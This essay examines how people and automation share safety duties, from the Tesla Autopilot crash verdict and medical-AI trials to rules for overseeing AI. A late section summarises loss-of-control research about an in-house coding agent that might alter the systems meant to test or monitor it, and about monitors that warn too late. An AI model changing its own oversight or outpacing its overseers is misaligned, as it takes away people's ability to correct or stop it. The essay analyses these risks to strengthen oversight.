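The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes George McGee's drive home to Key Largo, Florida, on the night of 25 April 2019 in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The cruise control kept to 45 miles per hour on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 while the car continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and bent down to get it.

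The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight on and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. About a minute earlier, McGee had received a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

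McGee had the time and authority to stop, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. But Tesla had a record of how he drove. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car locked the driver out of Autopilot. Tesla called this a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he often cleared them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

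### Was the car defective?

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

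The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, alleged three main defects. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in a motion after the trial.

| Feature | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Where Autopilot works | The manual said to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a county road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one Cadillac restricted the roads, and it was designed for hands-free driving |
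| Driver monitoring | Drivers could stay inattentive and easily clear a strikeout | Checking for hands on the wheel was normal practice, and only four cars used a camera |
| Braking and warnings | The car detected the obstacles but did nothing | No 2019 car could have avoided this crash, and braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms |

Tesla's argument about braking is the strongest of its three. Tesla says the detections came from software that was collecting data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. False alarms are also a real danger, and Uber delayed braking in its test car because of them. The argument about monitoring is weaker. Tesla could have made a strikeout last longer than a moment in park without new technology, and a common practice can still be a poor safeguard. According to Tesla, McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds,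 but the car could not determine from that where he was looking.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom thought the issue was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision.

McGee's testimony shows why the two questions differ. He understood his role responsibility, since he knew that stopping at the sign was his job, but his mental model of the car was wrong. He thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. Tesla may have encouraged such beliefs. One of its commercials said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could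 drive itself. A hazard analyst would have to take that share seriously, because a C1 controllability rating allows only 1% of drivers to fail.

### Did the design cause the crash?

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on this road would not have stopped him from accelerating. They also agreed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

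The judge let the case go to trial because, under Florida law, an act does not have to be the only or main cause to make someone liable. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. Their experts argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and research on level 2 systems supports the general claim that drivers look away more when the automation is on.

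That general claim is harder to apply to one driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that assistance raises the share of drivers who would reach for a dropped phone from 20% to 30%. A third of those who reach for it do so because of the assistance, but any one of them would probably have done it anyway. The strikeouts are better evidence because they concern McGee himself. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. Without Autopilot, he could still have dropped his phone, but he would have had to steer while he looked for it.

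Tesla is right about the last five seconds, but they were only a small part of the time in which someone could have prevented the crash. By then the company could act only through the software already in the car. It could have responded to the strikeouts during the previous three months.

### How the award reached $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla had to pay compensation of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The total losses below are calculated from Tesla's 33% share.

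| | Total loss | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | | About $243 million |

The jury divided the compensation between McGee and Tesla but imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone, so more than four-fifths of the award does not depend on the 33% figure. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla had declined to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reports.

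Before the trial, Bloom had dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. She wrote that the jury could reasonably find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla considers materially identical.

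In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total to about $170 million.

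In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending, so other courts can't yet treat the verdict as settled law.

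### A settlement and two unexplained stops

Many similar cases never reach a verdict. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Tesla Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway with its emergency lights flashing. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. Tesla settled with the family on undisclosed terms in September 2026, less than two months before the trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*.

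Autopilot was on when the car hit the truck. The car's data reportedly show that Mendoza Martinez generally kept contact with the wheel for the roughly 12 minutes Autopilot was active, but not whether he was watching the road. The family alleged that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misrepresented it. A judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let the misrepresentation claims proceed, but the case settled before the family had proved them.

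Two other deaths occurred when vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes the cases, which Electrek matched to reports that Tesla had filed with the US regulator. One driver died in Florida on 6 October 2025 and the other in Arizona on 31 October. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged in both crashes, but redacted its account of each crash, the software version and the entry on where the system was designed to work.

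It is therefore unknown why the cars stopped. The automation may have braked for something that wasn't there, the driver may have braked, or the car may have stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings. An analyst would recommend a different remedy for each. If the automation stopped the car without reason, the driver may have had very little time to realise this and accelerate before the next vehicle arrived.

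### Other ways to divide the duty

The Florida jury could divide fault between the driver and the maker. A Chinese court ruling reported in February 2026 applied a simpler rule, under which the driver stays responsible whenever assistance is on. This rule is easy to understand, gives drivers no excuse for going to sleep, and fits the design of level 2 systems. But it doesn't address whether the car helps the driver stay attentive. A court that looked only at the driver's duty would not need to ask why McGee could clear a strikeout so easily.

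Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over when the car makes a proper request. The request must give the user enough time to do so, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

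This matches responsibility to control much better than a rule that always blames the person in the driving seat. But it would not have helped McGee, because a level 2 car doesn't qualify and its driver is still an ordinary driver in law. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

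UN Regulation 171 covers the systems that the British exemption leaves out, which a driver must supervise. It sets requirements for these systems but does not decide who pays after a crash. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, escalate its warnings if they are not, and respond if the driver still does nothing. It must also be able to stop a persistently disengaged driver from using the system for the rest of the trip. Manufacturers must not describe the system misleadingly. These rules address several of the faults alleged in the Florida case, but the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

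The regulation has been in force since 2024. Dutch authorities used it in April 2026 to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system the driver in the Texas crash overrode. In September, Popa reported that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. The Dutch regulator kept its safety reasoning confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check what it assumed about drivers.

### Does liability prevent crashes?

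Liability gives carmakers a financial reason to address foreseeable misuse. If drivers bear the whole cost whenever they break a rule, a company can profit from a feature that tempts them to break it. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the Eleventh Circuit that product liability and punitive damages encourage safer products. The association's members earn money from such cases, but the incentive is plausible. After the Florida verdict, a manufacturer with records of thousands of strikeouts would risk an expensive judgment if it did nothing about them.

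Business groups argue the opposite in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. They say the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without several others, and that Tesla might have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance. They also argue that juries judge old designs in hindsight, after features that were rare in 2019 have become common. They expect companies to respond by leaving out features that would save lives.

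The warning about hindsight is fair, particularly for automatic braking. The rest of the argument assumes that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. If lane centring makes some drivers stop watching the road, a company that sells it has added a hazard as well as a safety feature, and it is reasonable to expect a safeguard. An unpredictable $200 million penalty may still be a poor way to get one, because engineers cannot work out from it how good their driver monitoring has to be. Regulation 171 sets requirements they can test against before the car goes on sale.

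Liability can also encourage companies to rely on warning text. Under Florida law, a judge can reject a failure-to-warn claim without a jury if the warning was accurate, clear and unambiguous. The claim also usually fails if the driver never read the warning, unless the manufacturer's own conduct kept them from reading it. A company therefore has a reason to write down every duty it wants the driver to have, whether or not drivers can perform it. The business groups themselves say that adding warnings will lead people to ignore all of them.

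A defective design claim limits this tactic. Tesla's manual told McGee not to use the steering feature on roads like Card Sound Road, but the jury could still ask why the car let him. Becker and colleagues likewise gave no credit for warnings in a manual in their hazard analysis. Tesla knew on 23 occasions that McGee was ignoring a warning. Courts would give carmakers a better incentive by giving little weight to warnings that the carmakers knew drivers were ignoring.

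Even a well-targeted penalty takes effect slowly. The courts are still dealing with the 2019 Florida crash more than seven years later. In the meantime, NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla recalled cars to strengthen the controls. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later counted 20 crashes in recalled cars and began to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

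Lawsuits can also make companies less willing to share what they know. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In August, Tesla had argued that the court previously found no bad faith. A trial can make such data public, as this one did, but a confidential settlement can keep it from the engineers who design the next car.

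## What changes when the automation is an AI system

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that made MCAS push the nose down, so an analyst could read them and ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong. Developers of a neural network train it on examples, such as labelled photographs of roads, instead of writing such rules. The training sets a very large number of internal values that together determine what the network does. Some AI systems only advise a person, such as by marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. Others, known as agents, take a series of actions by themselves, such as writing and running code, to reach a goal.

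### What is new for the analyst

Rushby, Degani and Heymann searched for automation surprises by comparing the automation's modes with the operator's mental model. An analyst can still do this for the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the rules that switch lane centring on and off. The network itself has no complete list of modes to compare with the operator's mental model. It may recognise worn lane markings in almost any light and then fail on one combination of shadow and wet asphalt that nobody has tested.

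Developers can sometimes prove that a system meets its requirements even when it learns. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes an automated co-pilot that learned how early a pilot wanted a warning about an unreliable sensor. The developers proved that the system still met every requirement, probably because learning could change so little of it. In related work on alerts during landing, they had no principled way to decide when to stop training. They ran 50 trials and saw the values settle after about 35, but different starting values could have led to a different result.

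The limits of a learned system are also hard to state. A manufacturer can state in the manual that cruise control works above a certain speed, but a neural network works in situations that sufficiently resemble its training data, and a driver can't judge that resemblance by looking at the road. Users may not discover the limits through experience either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial program that warned staff in hundreds of US hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

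Updates can also invalidate what users have learned about the system. A driver may learn over months of use that lane centring struggles on one bend. A retrained network may handle that bend but fail on another, while the buttons and displays stay the same. Ordinary software updates can do this too, but their developers can list the rules they changed.

Finally, agents can work faster than people can check. A lane-centring system makes many corrections a second, but the driver can judge them together by watching where the car goes. A coding agent's changes may be unrelated, so a reviewer has to check each one separately.

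The human side of the problem long predates AI. People have the same reason to stop checking an AI system that usually works as they had with the automated meters in Parasuraman's experiments. Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a machine that decides better than they do also applies. Analysts can still use STPA, because they can identify steering towards a pedestrian as unsafe without knowing why a network might do it. The later step of finding causes is harder, because a designer can't tell what to change from a cause like "the network misread the image".

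### A trial in which AI support helped

The best evidence that people and AI can share a safety task well comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every woman's X-rays.

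An earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explains how the AI group divided the work. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score. The score determined what happened next:

| Risk score | Who read the X-rays | AI marks on suspicious areas |
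|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | None |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | Shown after a first reading without them |
| 10 | Two radiologists | Shown after a first reading without them |
| Highest 1% of all examinations | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong | Shown after a first reading without them |

This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. Of all cancers that appeared at screening or before the next round, screening found 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

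The main purpose of the trial was to check that AI support did not increase interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set.

The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer diagnosed between screening rounds. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, and finding them earlier could help, but some may be overdiagnosed.

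In this trial, at least one radiologist read each examination, looking at the images before seeing any of the AI's marks. The radiologists therefore kept doing the task their judgement depended on, rather than just monitoring the AI, and the AI indicated where a second reading was most worthwhile. They saw the risk score from the start, however, so a low score could have made them less careful. If it did, the harm was too small to cancel the overall benefit.

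The results may not transfer to every clinic. The trial used one AI product, and all readings took place at one hospital unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the second readings or the instruction to recall the highest-risk women.

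### Colonoscopy before and after AI

AI can also help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues asked how well doctors perform without AI once they are used to having it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it into routine practice. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

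The study was not randomized, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and that habit might be easier to reverse. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts or whether it occurs in other specialties.

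The drop in doctors' unassisted performance matters to a hazard analyst whatever caused it. If a clinic plans to carry on without AI when the system breaks down, it shouldn't assume that its doctors will perform as well as they did before the AI was introduced. It would have to measure their unassisted performance again.

### When the advice is wrong

In one experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A hospital would soon stop using an AI that made so many mistakes, so the experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how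 often this happens in practice.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small study of ten British screening readers, the AI failed to mark some cancers. The readers typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone but only 39% with the AI. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a more recent randomized trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious mistakes into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether the course helped at all.

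People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that help is most useful when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked area of an X-ray, but a doctor checking a complete diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. This explanation fits the results, although none of the trials tested it directly.

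### A robot that holds the patient

Some people can't hold the position that a mammogram requires, and staff can't support them by hand because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype that uses two robot arms to support these patients.

The radiographer must confirm the patient's posture, approve the robot's planned movement, watch for discomfort and start the X-ray only when everything is still. The patient must keep still and say if something hurts. The team used STPA to find ways each of them might fail. For example, the radiographer might approve a plan without checking its safety margins, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe position.

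The radiographer has the authority and training for these duties but may act at the wrong moment, because the robot's state is not always obvious. The patient is in a weaker position, because they may meet the robot only once every three years and may be anxious, in pain or unable to speak up quickly. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore moved part of both duties into the machine. The revised design blocks the X-ray until the posture is stable, enforces a pause after each change of position and repeats the checks after an interruption. Either person can still stop the robot.

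These safeguards depend on heat sensors that estimate the patient's posture. If the sensors are wrong, the robot could report that an unstable posture is stable, and a radiographer who has come to rely on its reports might not check. The developers have tested the prototype on a mannequin and a member of the team, so they don't yet know how well the safeguards work with patients. Most of the hazards they found would also exist with a robot that had no AI, since they come from two people and a machine acting at the wrong time.

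### Electric aircraft with one pilot

Neogi and colleagues discuss electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities, with one pilot or none. The pilot would supervise more automation than a helicopter pilot does, have no second pilot to catch mistakes, and be expected to step in when something failed.

If the computer that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, it is unclear whether the pilot could save the aircraft. Neogi and colleagues say analysts may be unable to count on a pilot who has too little time, can't keep track of the situation or has lost the necessary skill. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have to show that the pilot has the time, awareness and skill to respond before it put a failure in a less serious class.

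Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated how staff monitor a drone delivery service with five vehicles and 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a weak battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy for a flight. The researchers tried several kinds of monitoring, and none detected the problem perfectly. Results depended on who had which information and when they checked. When the simulated staff were busy, they put off monitoring until it was too late. Real people might do better or worse, but they face the same pressure to avoid an immediate delivery delay by skipping a check, which usually has no consequences.

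One argument for keeping the pilot is that pilots deal with events that designers never considered. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist for the problem. An AI system trained on known situations may be weakest in such cases. The review covered only incidents that ended well, so it doesn't show how often pilots fail.

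### Ships with a distant operator

In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined STPA with a classification of human error and found 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's systems. The operator has to monitor the ship's condition, change its course or speed when necessary and exchange information with nearby vessels. Possible obstacles include late or missing data, too many signals at once and an unclear division of tasks between operators.

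The analysis doesn't make clear whether this operator is on the ship or on shore. In the analysis, the operator carries out commands from a control centre on shore, which suggests someone on board, but the operator's poor awareness is later attributed to distance from the ship. An analyst should settle this first, because only an operator on the bridge can look out of the window when the display freezes.

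In *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025) consider an operator in a control centre on shore who must take over steering and speed in an emergency. They found that the interface might not allow the operator to override the autonomous system, which would leave the operator without the authority to take over, or might deliver information too late for the operator to act.

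One of their remedies is to make the operator confirm information before carrying out a critical action. This could prevent a mistaken command, but it would also delay a correct one, and they list late commands as a hazard. Confirmation suits a planned change of route better than an emergency turn. Both ship studies were based on experts' judgement or published material, so they show which obstacles operators might face but not how often those obstacles occur.

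### When the AI is also the thing to control

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Two recent projects use STPA to study this problem. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can be both a controller that acts on its surroundings and a process that people have to control by training, monitoring and, if necessary, stopping it.

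A person supervising an AI system has to monitor both the system and its surroundings, as a driver using lane centring does. Barrett and colleagues provide a list of prompts for finding causes in each part of the control loop. However, they consider only a simple loop and leave out several harder cases, including groups of AI agents and controllers that combine a human with an AI. Their framework therefore doesn't yet cover a person and an AI system that share a task.

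*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it, where it might change the systems meant to test or monitor it. An engineer gives the agent tasks and submits its work, a reviewer decides whether to accept the code, and a safety team can shut the agent down.

The safety team has the authority to stop the agent but may not be able to do so in time. In one scenario, the team stops the agent only after it has done something harmful, either because the warning arrived late or the team had to follow a slow decision procedure. The published material that the analysis relies on describes a 30-minute monitoring delay. Some monitoring happens only after a work session has ended, so a warning may come after the company has adopted the code.

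The agent explains its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this could influence even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this by hiding the explanation from some reviewers until they had made a first judgement, much as the Swedish radiologists read the X-rays before they saw the marks.

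Their analysis also shows how good safeguards can weaken through ordinary use:

- The amount of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, and the company gradually adds exceptions to its rules.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later work.

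Authority is also unclear in some places. Published documents specify who may expand an agent's use before an audit is complete, but not who may restrict it. The company may have assigned that authority privately. If it hasn't, everyone could agree that an agent is dangerous, but no one would have clear authority to restrict its use.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company from public documents, and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They say they have not confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice. They suggest measurements that would help to find out, including the time from alert to intervention, the amount of code per reviewer and the number of exceptions to the rules.

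### Human oversight in European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

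These requirements cover information and authority well. They don't set a minimum time for a person to respond, although a system that acted before anyone could intervene would hardly count as effectively overseen. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The trial with 44 trained doctors gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, so a developer should test whether overseers catch mistakes as well as warn them about the bias.

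The article covers only some of the settings where people and AI share control. As passed in 2024, the Act covers AI in many medical devices and in uses such as recruitment, but leaves cars, aircraft and ships mainly to their own safety laws. It set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There is therefore little experience of how regulators will judge whether oversight is effective.

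For aviation, EASA has divided AI systems into levels according to how they work with people:

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person perceive or understand information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal, and they can redistribute tasks as they go | Partial |
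| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when intervention is needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA uses "human-AI teaming" for levels 2A and 2B. At level 2B, collaboration, the division of work can change during the flight. The pilot then needs to know what the AI is doing and which tasks it is currently responsible for, or each may leave the same task to the other. Level 3A shares a weakness with a level 3 car, since the person depends on the system to detect that it needs help. A network that misclassifies a situation may output high confidence in the wrong answer and never send the alert.

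Like SAE's levels, these describe intended roles, so a pilot with full authority at level 2A may still be unable to keep up with the system's decisions.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Suppose a software developer supervises several coding agents, and each must ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The developer can refuse any request, so they have full authority. In one working day the agents make 600 requests, six of which would cause serious harm if approved, such as deleting customers' data.

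A proper check takes two minutes, so checking every request would take 20 hours. The developer has two hours, which leaves 12 seconds per request. The company could instead let the agents take low-risk actions freely and send only the riskiest requests to the developer. The table compares these policies using invented figures for how many harmful requests the developer would recognise.

| Requests reviewed | Time for each | Harmful requests among them | Share recognised | Harmful actions missed per day |
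|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 12 seconds | 6 | 30% | 4.2 |
| Riskiest 120 | 1 minute | 5.4 | 75% | About 2 |
| Riskiest 60 | 2 minutes | 4 | 90% | 2.4 |

Missed harmful actions include those the developer never sees. Reviewing fewer requests more carefully halves the misses, but reviewing too few lets more harmful actions through unseen. The result also depends on how well the company sorts the requests. If it chose the 120 at random, they would include only about 1.2 harmful ones, and about five harmful actions would get through each day, more than with a quick look at everything. Because safety now depends on the sorting software, the company has to test it as a safety device.

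None of these policies is good enough if a single mistake could permanently delete the customers' data. A backup that the agents can't reach would protect the data even if the developer approved the wrong command. The company could also require a second person to approve the few irreversible actions.

A developer with a stop button instead of an approval step can still act too late. An agent that acts every six seconds takes 300 actions in 30 minutes. If a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the developer, stopping the agent prevents only later actions. The agent should therefore pause on its own before any irreversible action.

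The share of harmful requests that a person recognises also depends on how hard the requests are to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. A change spread across 30 files is harder to check than a command to delete a named folder. Breaking up the large change could make it easier to check but would also increase the number of requests.

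In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. The following month, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

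The first two figures suggest that many people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible use of limited time, and the extra interruptions are a sign that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But people who find the agent reliable may be more likely to keep using it, so the difference between new and experienced users doesn't prove that individuals change their habits. Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having thought of a better approach.

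The approval rate is just as hard to interpret, because approving 93% of requests could be too cautious if almost all of them were harmless, but would be reckless if one in ten was dangerous. A company could get clearer evidence by occasionally inserting a request that a careful person should refuse, in a test environment where it can do no harm, and counting how many people approve it.
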